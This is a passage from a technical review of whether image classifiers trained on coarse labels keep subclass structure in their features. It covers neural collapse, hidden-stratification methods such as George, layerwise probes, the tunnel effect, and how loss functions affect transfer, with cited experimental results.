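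The kind of label mattered as well as the number. Random labels gave the worst results of all the groupings Hong and colleagues tried. Labels made by running k-means on features from CLIP (a model trained to match images with text) worked much better when they clustered each broad group separately than when clusters could cross group boundaries. These results fit the idea that coarse labels leave useful features unlearned. But they measured accuracy after retraining, so the experiments do not show how much subclass information the coarsely trained networks contained.

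### Broad categories come first

The frequency argument also suggests an order of learning. Features shared by many classes appear in more images, so a network should learn broad categories before narrow ones even if its labels are narrow. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, found this order in several kinds of network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. (A hypernym is a broader term, as "dog" is for "bulldog".)

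The researchers sorted the 1,000 classes into 398 animals, 522 artefacts and 80 others, and counted a prediction as correct if it fell in the right group, even if the exact class was wrong. Because guesses spread evenly over the classes would fall in the right group about 44% of the time, they made a second set of groups with the same sizes but randomly chosen classes. A ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy after 6 epochs for the natural groups and after 64 for the random ones. With the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 trained on all 100 classes also improved faster on the official groups than on random ones.

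Malashin and colleagues also compared distances between classes in the features with those in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. The correlation rose rapidly in the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the later layers midway through training, and then declined. The similarity that faded was between classes with different labels, as in Zhao and colleagues' artificial languages, so the decline does not show whether differences between subclasses with the same label fade too.

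A network trained only on the 20 superclasses does not need to tell rockets from tractors, because they share a label. Yet in the three ResNets that Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer followed through training, the measures of subclass clustering rose, mainly in the first few epochs and again around epoch 150, when a cut in the learning rate also raised the training accuracy. The networks were learning to distinguish subclasses as they got better at predicting the superclass labels. This would be expected if some of the features that help to identify a superclass, such as the shape of a rocket, appear in only one of its subclasses.

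## Finding hidden subclasses by clustering a classifier's features

If subclasses form separate groups in the last layer, clustering should find them even if nobody has labelled them. This matters in medicine, where a classifier can have high average accuracy and still fail on an important subclass. One well-known network for chest X-rays was much worse at recognising collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain. Drains are the usual treatment, so the patients without one were those who most needed a diagnosis.

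Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, call this problem hidden stratification. Their method, George, which they first presented in 2020, has three steps:

1. Train a network on the coarse labels in the usual way.
2. Take the last-layer features of the training images, reduce them to one or two dimensions, and cluster the images of each class separately.
3. Train a new network on the same coarse labels, but protect the cluster with the highest average loss.

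With $n_c$ images in cluster $c$, the third step minimises

$$\max_c\ \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in c}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, and a rare subclass contributes very little to that average. Sohoni and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has two features. One class has a common subclass centred at $(4,4)$ and a rare one at $(-4,2)$, and the other class is its mirror image through the origin. The classifier assigns an image to the first class if its score is positive. As the rare subclasses shrink, ordinary training with a limit on the size of the weights approaches the direction $(1,1)$. This direction gives the common subclass a score of 8 and the rare one a score of $-2$, so the classifier gets almost all of the rare subclass wrong. The direction $(-1,4)$ gives both a score of 12.

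### Results on four datasets

Sohoni and colleagues tested George on four tasks with two classes each. In Waterbirds, the network has to tell land birds from water birds, and 95% of the training images show the bird on the matching background. In CelebA, it has to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 6% of the blond people are men. In U-MNIST, it has to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with 95% of the 8s removed. ISIC contains photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions, and about half of the benign images include a brightly coloured patch.

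Accuracy on the worst subclass rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds, from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA and from 93.9% to 95.7% on U-MNIST. Overall accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. The paper's headline gain of 22 points, from 60.7% to 83.3%, is also for Waterbirds. For that result, the researchers chose among saved versions of the network based on validation images in which the rare subclasses were more common than in training.

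George brought no clear benefit on ISIC. The measure was the probability that a random malignant image gets a higher malignancy score than a random benign one. For benign lesions without a patch, this probability went from 0.922 to 0.912 with George. Retraining with the true subclass labels gave 0.923, so better clusters would probably not have helped.

The researchers also compared the clusters with the true subclasses on the training images. In the table, precision is the share of a cluster's images that belong to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass that the cluster contains. At least 70% of the training runs produced a cluster that reached both the precision and the recall listed.

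| Subclass | Share of its class | What the method clustered | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds on land | 5% | loss component | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Land birds on water | 5% | loss component | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Blond men | 6% | loss component | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Digit 8 | 1.2% | two-dimensional map | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Benign lesions without a patch | 48% | two-dimensional map | 0.99 | 0.59 |
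| Benign lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | two-dimensional map | 0.77 | 0.92 |

The loss component is a single number for each image that gives its position along the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that clustering it amounts to "just picking the examples that the original network got wrong", or nearly got wrong. The maps came from UMAP, which, like t-SNE, is designed to keep near neighbours close together.

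The two datasets with the largest gains are therefore the weakest evidence that subclasses form groups in the features. On Waterbirds, the method mostly found images the network had trouble with, many of them birds on the wrong background. This was enough to help because water birds on land make up 5% of their class but 19% of the cluster, so they count almost four times as much in the cluster's average loss as in the class's. On CelebA, the clusters may not have helped, because retraining worked better when the groups were the two classes or random subsets of them.

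The best evidence for separate groups comes from ISIC, where accuracy did not improve. Lesions without a patch had low recall only because the method split them into several clusters. After these clusters were merged, precision exceeded 0.99 and recall exceeded 0.97. Worst-subclass accuracy after retraining is therefore a poor measure of how well the first network separated its subclasses.

### What an accuracy gap implies

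Sohoni and colleagues give a reason to expect that a poorly classified subclass can be found in the features. The network's output is a fixed function of the features, so if two subclasses differ in accuracy, their feature distributions must differ too.

Suppose a class contains 100 images of each of two subclasses, and the network classifies 90 of the first and 60 of the second correctly. The first subclass then makes up 90 of the 150 correctly classified images (60%), and the second makes up 40 of the 50 errors (80%). Assigning every correctly classified image to the first subclass and every error to the second would put 130 of the 200 images, or 65%, in the right subclass.

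For two equally large subclasses with accuracies $x$ and $y$, where $x\ge y$, this rule sorts a share of

$$\frac{x+(1-y)}{2}=\frac12+\frac{x-y}{2}$$

correctly. Even a 30-point gap guarantees only 65%, although a better rule based on all the features might do much better. The gap also doesn't show that the subclasses are clustered, because a single oval cloud lying across the decision boundary could produce the same numbers.

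When both accuracies reach 100%, the guarantee falls to 50%, which is no better than guessing. There are no errors left to form a second group, and the correct images are an even mix of the two subclasses. The subclasses may still be separable, but the argument no longer gives a reason to expect it. Since neural collapse develops after the training error reaches zero, the argument cannot explain why subclasses would remain separable during it.

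Collapse also weakens the argument when it relies on scores instead of errors. A network can be more confident about one subclass than the other even when it classifies both perfectly, but collapse shrinks this difference in confidence. With two collapsed classes, the loss component is the one direction that the NC1 ratio measures. Clustering the features along this direction could therefore miss subclasses that differ only at right angles to it, even if they are easy to find in the full features.

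Yang and colleagues recovered the original CIFAR-10 classes from merged labels after training accuracy had reached 100%. They point out that subclasses can form separate groups even without a performance gap between them, so accuracy gaps are one reason for subclasses to be separable but not a necessary one.

The ISIC results suggest the same thing. Ordinary networks classified every benign image correctly, mainly because benign images greatly outnumber malignant ones, so accuracy was the same for benign lesions with and without a patch. The two kinds still fell into different clusters more than 99% of the time. However, the networks separated malignant lesions less well from benign ones without a patch than from those with one, so the two kinds of benign lesion probably still received different scores. The networks had also trained for only 20 epochs and still misclassified many malignant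 images.

### Whether the benchmark networks had collapsed

Sohoni and colleagues did not measure variability collapse. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) measured it for ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds and CelebA. They suspected that the collapse might explain why retraining only the last layer on held-out images often improves accuracy on rare subclasses.

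The NC1 ratio fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant. It did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps, and its values on training and held-out images were within a factor of ten of each other. Hill and colleagues concluded that collapse was unlikely to affect these benchmarks much. Last-layer retraining worked mainly when the held-out images were better balanced across subclasses.

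Their measurement may understate the collapse in the last layer. They used 100,352 numbers per image, which matches the output of a ResNet-50 before it averages its 2,048 channels over 49 positions in the image. The linear classifier receives only the averages, and averaging may remove much of the variation within a class. For these two datasets, Sohoni and colleagues also trained their first network with much stronger weight decay than usual, because this pushed the images further apart along the loss component. Even so, these results don't show that George found subclasses in a collapsed network.

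### Reporting subtypes from last-layer clusters

Suppose a researcher trains a network to recognise a disease from images, clusters the network's features for the patients and reports two subtypes. If the network still made training errors, the two clusters could be easy and difficult images, a split that poor image quality could cause as easily as biology. The report should give the training accuracy and the NC1 ratio at the time of clustering, and compare the clusters with the network's errors and confidence. Repeating the analysis on versions of the network saved earlier in training would show whether the subtypes depend on when training stopped.

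It also matters whether the researcher clustered training images or new ones. George forms its clusters from training images and then assigns validation images to them. As with probes, success on new images doesn't show that the subclasses survived collapse on the training set. A network with no training errors can also make many errors on new images, so an accuracy gap may still separate the subclasses there even if it has disappeared from the training set.

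*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) clusters the features of a separate pretrained model, such as CLIP, together with the classifier's predictions. It forms groups from validation images and applies them to test images. This can reveal groups on which a classifier performs badly, even if its own last layer doesn't separate them. The clusters are therefore not evidence about the classifier's features.

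The number of clusters also needs justification. Sohoni and colleagues tried two to ten clusters per class and kept the number with the highest average silhouette score. They then split each cluster into five and kept the pieces that scored better, to catch small subclasses. The search starts at two, so it would find at least two clusters even in a class with no subclasses. When the method clusters a UMAP map, the score measures separation in the map, which may differ from separation in the original features.

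A higher silhouette score did not always mean a better match with the true subclasses. On CelebA, Sohoni and colleagues also clustered features from BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection. This raised the precision for blond men from 0.14 to 0.93, and worst-subclass accuracy after retraining reached 87.3%. But the BiT clusters had a much lower silhouette score, so the automatic procedure would have rejected them.

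Accuracy after retraining is not a precise guide to the number of subclasses either. On U-MNIST, each class contains five digits. Fixing the number of clusters per class gave these results:

| Clusters per class | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-subclass accuracy | 95.0% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 94.4% | 90.8% |

Five clusters worked best, but ten did almost as well, so the number of subclasses is uncertain. This matters little if the goal is only a more reliable classifier, but it matters when reporting disease subtypes, because the number of subtypes is part of the finding.

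Researchers can check an unexpected cluster against image records that the network did not receive, as they did for the biopsy group in ISIC. In 70% of the runs, the lesions without a patch split further, and at least 77% of the images in one of the resulting clusters came from lesions that had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The split did not appear in the other 30% of runs, so a single training run could not have established or ruled out the subtype.

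### Using errors instead of clusters

More recent work on these benchmarks often looks for subclasses without clustering the features. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) build a network with branches. After a first round of training, each class splits into an "easy" branch for the training images the network classified correctly and a "hard" branch for those it misclassified. Further rounds can split the branches again.

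They give a formula for how many of the errors should come from rare subclasses. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the images have a background that matches the label, and the network's prediction follows the background except in a share $\epsilon$ of cases. The proportion of errors that come from images with the wrong background is then

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

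For $\rho=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, this is 72%, although such images make up only 5% of the data.

The hard branch for land birds captured 82.2% of the land birds on water, and the hard branch for blond people captured 73.3% of the blond men. The branching network's worst-subclass accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. Both results were well above George's and not far below the 90.7% and 89.3% achieved by retraining with the true subclass labels. On U-MNIST, where George had clustered a map of the features, the branching network did slightly worse than George, at 93.7%. The methods also differ in other ways, so replacing clusters with errors may not be the only cause of these differences in accuracy.

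Errors are less useful for finding a subclass that the network classifies well. On ISIC, the hard branch captured only 47.3% of the benign lesions without a patch, while George's merged clusters contained over 97% of them. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when the features of a rare subclass are easy to learn. The method also needs training errors, because every image would go to the easy branch if the first round reached 100% training accuracy.

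Garg and colleagues describe two older methods that avoid this problem. Just Train Twice (2021) stops training the first network early, while it still makes mistakes, and gives the images it misclassified more weight in a second round. XRM (2024) trains two networks on separate halves of the data and uses each one's confident mistakes on the half it has not seen. Both methods rely on predictions, so they don't show whether the features of an earlier checkpoint contain clearer subclasses.

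*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) comes closer to testing earlier layers. It compares linear probes with a clustering method that finds groups only where sparsely populated regions separate them. In a vision transformer, probe accuracy levelled off around block 18 for 300 classes and around block 11 for the broader division into animals and objects. The clusters began to match each division a few blocks earlier. Clustering also revealed changes in later layers that the probes missed because their accuracy had already levelled off. A search for hidden subclasses could therefore miss useful structure if it used only the last layer or chose a layer by probe accuracy alone. But the experiment tested known categories, not subclasses hidden inside a training label.

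## Probing every layer of a trained classifier

Most of the evidence on collapse and subclasses comes from the last hidden layer. If the difference between poodles and beagles is missing there, some earlier layer must have removed it, because the images contained it.

### Why later layers cannot add information

In a plain network such as VGG, each layer computes its output from the output of the previous layer and nothing else. Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, write such a network as a chain of functions, $g=l^{(k)}\circ\cdots\circ l^{(1)}$. If a poodle and a beagle have identical features at one layer, they have identical features at every later layer. More generally, any rule that predicts breed from the output of layer 10 also yields a rule for the output of layer 9: run layer 10, then apply the rule. The best possible accuracy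 can therefore stay the same or fall from one layer to the next, but it can't rise. In information theory this is the data processing inequality. For a subclass label $s$ and features $h_j$ at layer $j$,

$$I(s;h_{j+1})\le I(s;h_j).$$

The limit applies to the best possible rule, but a linear probe can do better on a later layer than on an earlier one. Suppose a layer has a single feature $x$, with half of the poodles at $-1$, the other half at $1$ and all beagles at $0$. The best single threshold classifies only 75% of the dogs correctly. If the next layer has two units that output $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, poodles land at $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$ and beagles at $(0,0)$. A straight line now separates the breeds perfectly, although the second layer added no information. A later layer can also magnify a small difference, unless earlier layers have reduced it to exactly zero.

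In networks with shortcuts, such as ResNets, the argument holds from one block's output to the next, but not always for layers inside a block. The shortcut can carry information past these layers, so a probe on one of them can miss information that reappears at the end of the block. Many studies also average each channel over all image positions before fitting a probe. The averages at one layer do not determine the averages at the next, which is another reason a probe on averages can improve with depth.

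If a probe on the last layer can recover the subclasses, every earlier block must therefore contain the information needed to tell them apart, though perhaps not in a form that a linear probe could read. The network that Yang and colleagues trained on five merged CIFAR-10 labels still had enough information in its last layer to sort over 93% of test images into the ten original classes, so each earlier block must have had at least as much. A failed probe on the last layer doesn't show where the information was lost.

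### Nearest class means in earlier layers

Ben-Shaul and Dekel applied NC4 to intermediate layers. At each layer they computed the class means of the training images, gave every image the label of the nearest mean, and counted how often this label differed from the network's final output. They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks with SGD for 350 epochs. At the end of training, the two labels differed on the following percentages of test images.

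| Dataset | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | After averaging over positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15.57 | 10.05 | 3.97 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| FashionMNIST | 26.44 | 21.20 | 16.62 | 9.01 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.88 | 40.80 | 25.59 | 10.22 | 0.37 |
| STL-10 | 59.84 | 56.96 | 51.36 | 15.32 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.62 | 69.76 | 58.56 | 37.82 | 5.23 |

Disagreement fell at every step on every dataset. The largest fall on CIFAR-100, about 33 percentage points, came from the final averaging, which has no trainable weights. Averaging removes differences that depend only on where something appears in the image, but it would keep a breed difference that shows up in the channel averages.

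Ben-Shaul and Dekel also took the same measurements when training accuracy first reached 99.5%. Between then and the end of training, disagreement on CIFAR-100 fell from 18.76% to 5.23% after averaging, but only from 77.19% to 76.62% in the first stage. On CIFAR-10 it rose slightly in the fourth stage, from 9.17% to 10.22%. Training past zero error had most of its effect at the end of the network. These figures don't test whether the early stages keep subclasses, as one would expect if long training also removes them, because a layer can put every dog nearest to the "dog" mean while poodles and beagles remain far apart.

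In the same paper, Ben-Shaul and Dekel tested the effect of pulling the images of a class together in intermediate layers. They added a training penalty on the squared distance between each image's features and the mean of its class in the current batch. Final test accuracy rose on all five datasets, from 54.11% to 56.65% on STL-10, from 53.31% to 54.29% on CIFAR-100 and by less than 0.3 points on the others. This is some evidence against the idea that spread within a class helps a network classify new images, which was one interpretation of the correlations reported by Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer. However, the penalty was weak, and a network could reduce it by shrinking each class without merging its subclasses.

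### Whether variance falls early or late

Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured the NC1 ratio itself in every hidden layer. They trained a six-layer fully connected network, a VGG-11 and a ResNet-18 on MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a squared-error loss and no augmentation. In most of these networks the ratio fell steadily through the shallower layers and then levelled off. The angles between class means kept approaching equal spacing up to the last layer. They concluded that the early layers do most of the gathering within each class, while the later ones mainly move the classes apart.

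Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer found almost the opposite in their ResNets trained on the CIFAR-100 superclasses, where the variance ratios rose with depth and dropped sharply only in the last hidden layer. The type of network can't fully explain the difference, because both studies include ResNets.

CIFAR-100 was the exception in the experiments of Parker and colleagues. Its within-class variability did not fall significantly during training, and the measurements were noisy. The dataset doesn't prevent collapse in early layers, though. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto followed the same design for their fully connected networks, and on CIFAR-100 the NC1 ratio fell both with depth and with training. The noise may come from the ratio, which divides the within-class variance by the between-class variance separately in each direction. With 100 classes there are 99 such directions, and the class means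 may barely differ in some of them. A single direction with a within-class variance of 0.01 and a between-class variance of 0.0001 adds 1 to the ratio (100 divided by the number of classes), even if each class's images have gathered tightly in the other 98.

The two studies' results most likely differ because they measured different things. The NC1 ratio covers all neurons in a layer, whereas Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer's neuron variance ratio covers only the five with the highest values for each class. Suppose a network has 20 equally common superclasses and a layer of 256 neurons. Five of these neurons have the value 1 for rockets and 0 for every other image. The others are spread evenly over the superclasses, and each has the value 1 for all images of its superclass and 0 for the rest. Rockets are a fifth of their superclass, so the five rocket neurons have a standard deviation of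 0.4 within it and about 0.1 over all images, which gives a neuron variance ratio of 4. The NC1 ratio of the layer, however, is below 0.0001. As neurons specialise with depth, the neuron variance ratio can therefore rise while the NC1 ratio falls.

The labels also differed. Parker and colleagues used all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, while Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer used the 20 superclasses. Each superclass contains five classes, so a network has more variation to remove within a superclass than within a single class. No experiment has changed only the labels while measuring both ratios at every layer, so it is unclear how much the labels contributed.

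### The tunnel effect

One reason to fit probes is that variance measures cannot show whether a layer has lost a distinction or only shrunk it. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or CINIC-10, then attached a linear probe to every layer. CINIC-10 adds shrunken ImageNet photographs to the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They first trained the probes to predict the same labels the networks had learned.

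In every network, probe accuracy came close to its final value well before the last layer. Masarczyk and colleagues call the layers up to that point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. The table gives the first layer at which a probe reached 95% or 98% of the final accuracy.

| Network | Training data | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | layer 4 | layer 5 |
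| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | layer 7 | layer 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | layer 8 | layer 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | layer 7 | layer 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | layer 20 | layer 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | layer 29 | layer 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | layer 17 | layer 17 |

When the researchers made the fully connected networks deeper, the extractor stayed the same length and only the tunnel grew.

The tunnel compresses the features. In the VGG-19, variance within classes fell through these layers while the distances between class means grew. The researchers also counted the directions in which the features had at least a thousandth of the variance they had in the direction where they varied most. This count fell to about the number of classes in the VGG networks and in the fully connected networks, even though the fully connected networks had no weight decay. In a VGG-19 it fell within the first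 75 training steps and stayed low, so this part of the compression began long before the terminal phase. But this count would miss a small difference between breeds. A direction in which the features spread a fiftieth as far as in the top direction has only 1/2,500 of its variance and would not be counted, even if it separated poodles from beagles perfectly.

Masarczyk and colleagues tested what the compression removes by fitting new probes for ten classes of CIFAR-100 to networks trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then fell. Results were similar for other datasets, including flowers, food and pets. Accuracy fell least on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. The tunnel therefore preserved distinctions better when the network had learned to make them.

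They published these accuracies only as curves, but they gave exact numbers for a related experiment. They trained a VGG-19 on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five, which made it forget much of what it had learned about the first five. A new linear classifier for the first five classes reached 74.4% accuracy when attached directly to the extractor, but only 56.1% when attached after the tunnel. Guessing would give 20%.

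Some of this loss may come from the probes. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the researchers trained them for 30 passes through the data in batches of 512 images, using the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001. Ten classes of CIFAR-100 have 5,000 training images, so a probe trained on them takes about 300 steps. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so no weight could move much further than 0.3. If compression had shrunk a difference in a single feature to 0.01, that feature could change the probe's score by only about 0.003. Such a probe can miss a distinction that longer training would find, unless one rescales the features first. The earlier layers of a VGG network also output many more numbers than the last one, so a probe on those layers has more features to use.

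Masarczyk and colleagues also trained ResNets without their shortcuts. On CIFAR-10, these networks reached their final probe accuracy two layers earlier, and their accuracy on CIFAR-100 classes fell more steeply in the tunnel. Since only the shortcuts changed, this result supports the idea that VGG was the exception in Yang and colleagues' experiment because it has no shortcuts.

### When later layers lose less

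The networks of Masarczyk and colleagues all received images of 32 by 32 pixels. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, asked whether the effect also occurs under other conditions. They trained 64 networks, most of them on 100 classes of ImageNet, and fitted 8,604 linear probes to their layers. Each network faced eight other datasets. Harun and colleagues divided the probe accuracy at the last hidden layer by the best accuracy at any layer,

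$$r=100\times\frac{a_{\text{last}}}{a_{\text{best}}},$$

so a network that loses nothing in its later layers scores 100%. This definition avoids a weakness of the earlier one. In a VGG-type network trained on small images, accuracy on other datasets began to fall at layer 9, but accuracy on the training task reached 95% of its final value only at layer 14.

Of the 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80% of their best accuracy on average across the eight datasets, and only 4 retained 95% or more. Several choices greatly affected this.

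| Comparison | Average accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Without augmentation / with augmentation | 64.26% / 78.41% |
| VGG-type network with 17 layers / 11 layers | 69.41% / 89.19% |
| VGG-type network with pooling in every stage / no pooling in the first two | 64.85% / 84.40% |
| ResNet-34 / VGG-type network with 11 layers | 62.78% / 87.22% |

The last comparison was meant to test the effect of the number of weights per training image, but the networks also differ in depth and design. The pooling comparison has fewer other differences that could explain its result. Pooling shrinks the grid of positions, and on images of 32 by 32 pixels, early pooling leaves the later layers with very few positions.

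Resolution had less effect on retention than the paper's summary suggests. Moving from 32 to 64 pixels made no significant difference. A randomly chosen result at 224 pixels was better than one at 32 pixels about 60% of the time. The effect was large only on a score that multiplies accuracy on the training task by accuracy on the other dataset, both measured above chance. Sharper images can raise that score just by making both tasks easier, even if the later layers lose as much as before.

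The number of classes is the most relevant variable for subclasses. Harun and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 images spread across 10, 50 or 100 classes. With more classes, the networks retained much more of their accuracy on other datasets. When they kept 100 classes and varied the number of images in each from 100 to 700, the effect was relatively small. This suggests that a network trained with only a few coarse labels would lose the most accuracy. But the 10-class and 100-class networks were also trained on different kinds of objects, so variety in the images may have mattered as much as the labels. Merging the labels while keeping the same images would test the effect of coarse labels separately.

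The loss in later layers was mostly absent in eight widely used networks pretrained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with a weak effect in the two ResNet-50s. Many experiments on neural collapse, including those of Papyan and colleagues and of Parker and colleagues, used small images, few classes and no augmentation. Harun and colleagues found the greatest losses under roughly these conditions, so networks trained for practical use may keep more in their last layers than networks in collapse experiments.

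Harun and colleagues also repeated the experiment with two successive tasks, using a ResNet-18 and 50 ImageNet classes per task. This time, the later layers made the old classes easier to classify. After retraining, accuracy on the first task at 32 pixels was 45.60% with the extractor alone and 51.40% with the first task's tunnel added. At 224 pixels, the figures were 52.48% and 57.24%. Compression in late layers is therefore not always harmful, even for classes the network is no longer learning.

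Accuracy on another dataset is only indirect evidence about subclasses. A network trained on CIFAR-10 wasn't trained on the CIFAR-100 classes that the probes test, so its training neither rewarded nor penalised keeping them apart. By contrast, poodles and beagles were both in the training set as dogs, and the loss pushed the network to give them the same output, which might erase the difference more thoroughly. But the network may also have learned separate cues for them while learning to recognise dogs, as some networks did for rockets. The tunnel experiments therefore identify layers where subclasses might disappear, but don't show whether they do.

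### Groups that appear in order of meaning

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, looked for clusters in the layers of a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. They took 90,000 training images from 300 classes and estimated how densely the features were packed around each image. A peak is an image with a higher density than all its near neighbours. Every other image belongs to the peak reached by stepping repeatedly from it to the nearest denser neighbour. The method merges two peaks unless the density between them dips further than chance would explain, so unlike k-means, it can find a single group.

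The pixels formed two main peaks, roughly light images and dark ones, which had merged into one by layer 34. At layer 97 there were again two large peaks, now for animals and objects. Peaks for individual classes appeared only around layer 151. At layer 142, on average 10% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to its own class. Chance would give about 0.3%, so there was already some class structure, but the share jumped to 72% within the next ten layers.

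The single peak at layer 34 illustrates how classes can be present in features without being clustered. The later blocks computed everything from that layer's output, so it must have contained all the information the network used to tell 1,000 classes apart, yet a clustering method applied there would have found none of them.

The order from broad groups to narrow ones matches what Malashin and colleagues found over the course of training. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo's doctoral thesis, reports the same order in a vision transformer, so it isn't specific to very deep convolutional networks. In the transformer, the change was more gradual and the peaks were already visible in the middle of the network. In a generative model of images trained without labels, images of the same class were near neighbours in the middle layers, but the density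 peaks did not correspond to ImageNet classes.

All the groups in the ResNet-152 were either training labels or broader categories made up of several labels. If a network trained only on the label "dog" followed the same order, a peak for dogs would appear first and separate peaks for breeds would appear later, if at all. The training labels don't require the network to separate breeds. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer's scores are evidence that it may do so anyway, because subclasses became more distinct with depth in networks that had learned only superclasses.

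### Correlations between neurons

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto also tracked their measure of variation inside classes through every hidden layer. The measure compares the correlations between neurons in two random halves of a class. For each half, they ignored the signs of the correlations, kept the strongest set of links that connects all neurons without forming a loop, and sorted the strengths of these links. The measure is the mean squared difference between the two sorted lists.

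The difference between halves of the same class rose as the NC1 ratio fell, and this rise became steeper with depth from the third hidden layer onwards (from the fourth on CIFAR-100). Dividing this difference by the same difference between halves of different classes gives a quotient comparable to a ratio of within-class to between-class variance. In the last hidden layer, the quotient rose from 0.01–0.11 before training to 0.26–0.72 at the end. Across training runs and stages, its rank correlation with the NC1 ratio was about $-0.9$ on three datasets, but only $-0.21$ on CIFAR-100.

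The rise may come from neurons that respond to very few images. Suppose two neurons are active for only one of the 5,000 images in a class. Their correlation is 1 in the half that contains this image. In the other half both neurons are constant, and the researchers set the correlation to 0 in such cases. A few unusual images could therefore make the halves differ even if the class had no subclasses. The researchers corrected for neurons that were silent for whole classes, but this would not necessarily remove neurons that respond to a handful of images in most classes.

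Sorting the links also discards the information about which neurons they join. If one group of neurons responded to poodles and another to beagles, the list would record only how strong the links were, so even a reproducible list would not show whether the class contained subclasses.

### A direct test of subclasses at each layer

None of these experiments fitted probes for subclass labels at every layer of a network trained only on superclasses. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer came closest. They used subclass labels to study networks trained only on superclasses, but they measured how distinct the subclasses were rather than how accurately a probe could identify them.

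CIFAR-100 would make the missing experiment fairly simple. One would train a ResNet on the 20 superclasses until it had collapsed, as measured by the NC1 ratio, then fit a probe at the output of each block to choose among the five subclasses of an image's superclass, where guessing would give 20% accuracy. Rescaling the features at each block to the same overall variance would help to keep shrinkage from looking like a loss of information, although the probe might still need a long fit to pick up small differences. Running the same probes on the network with random weights, and on the network trained on all 100 classes, would help to interpret the result. If accuracy fell only at the last block, anyone who needed the subclasses could read them from the block before.

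## ImageNet classifiers trained with different loss functions

How closely a network gathers the images of a class also depends on its loss function, which most of the experiments so far did not vary. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained the same network, a ResNet-50, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet with nine different losses. They compared plain cross-entropy with eight alternatives, including these five:

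- Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1 and shares the remainder among all classes.
- Dropout here switches off only last-layer features.
- Extra weight decay pulls the weights of the last layer towards zero more strongly than the rest.
- Cosine softmax scales all feature vectors and weight vectors to length one, so the scores depend on the angles between them. (Softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities.)
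- Squared error penalises any departure from a score of 60 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

The researchers trained eight networks per loss, with data augmentation, for the number of epochs that gave the best accuracy on held-out images.

### Tighter classes and weaker transfer

To measure how tightly the classes gathered, Kornblith and colleagues scaled every feature vector to length one and compared the variance within classes with the total variance. With equally large classes, their index of class separation is

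$$R^2=1-\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{total}}}.$$

It is 0 if all classes have the same mean and 1 if every class has collapsed to a point.

They then froze the networks and fitted linear probes to the last-layer features for eight other image datasets. The table includes four of these: 101 kinds of food, 500 bird species (Birdsnap), 196 car models, and 37 breeds of cat and dog (Pets). All columns except class separation show accuracy in percent.

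| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Food | Birdsnap | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 74.6 | 55.4 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 72.7 | 53.6 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 0.461 | 72.6 | 53.6 | 54.7 | 92.6 |
| Extra weight decay | 77.7 | 0.572 | 70.6 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 92.4 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 62.0 | 45.4 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
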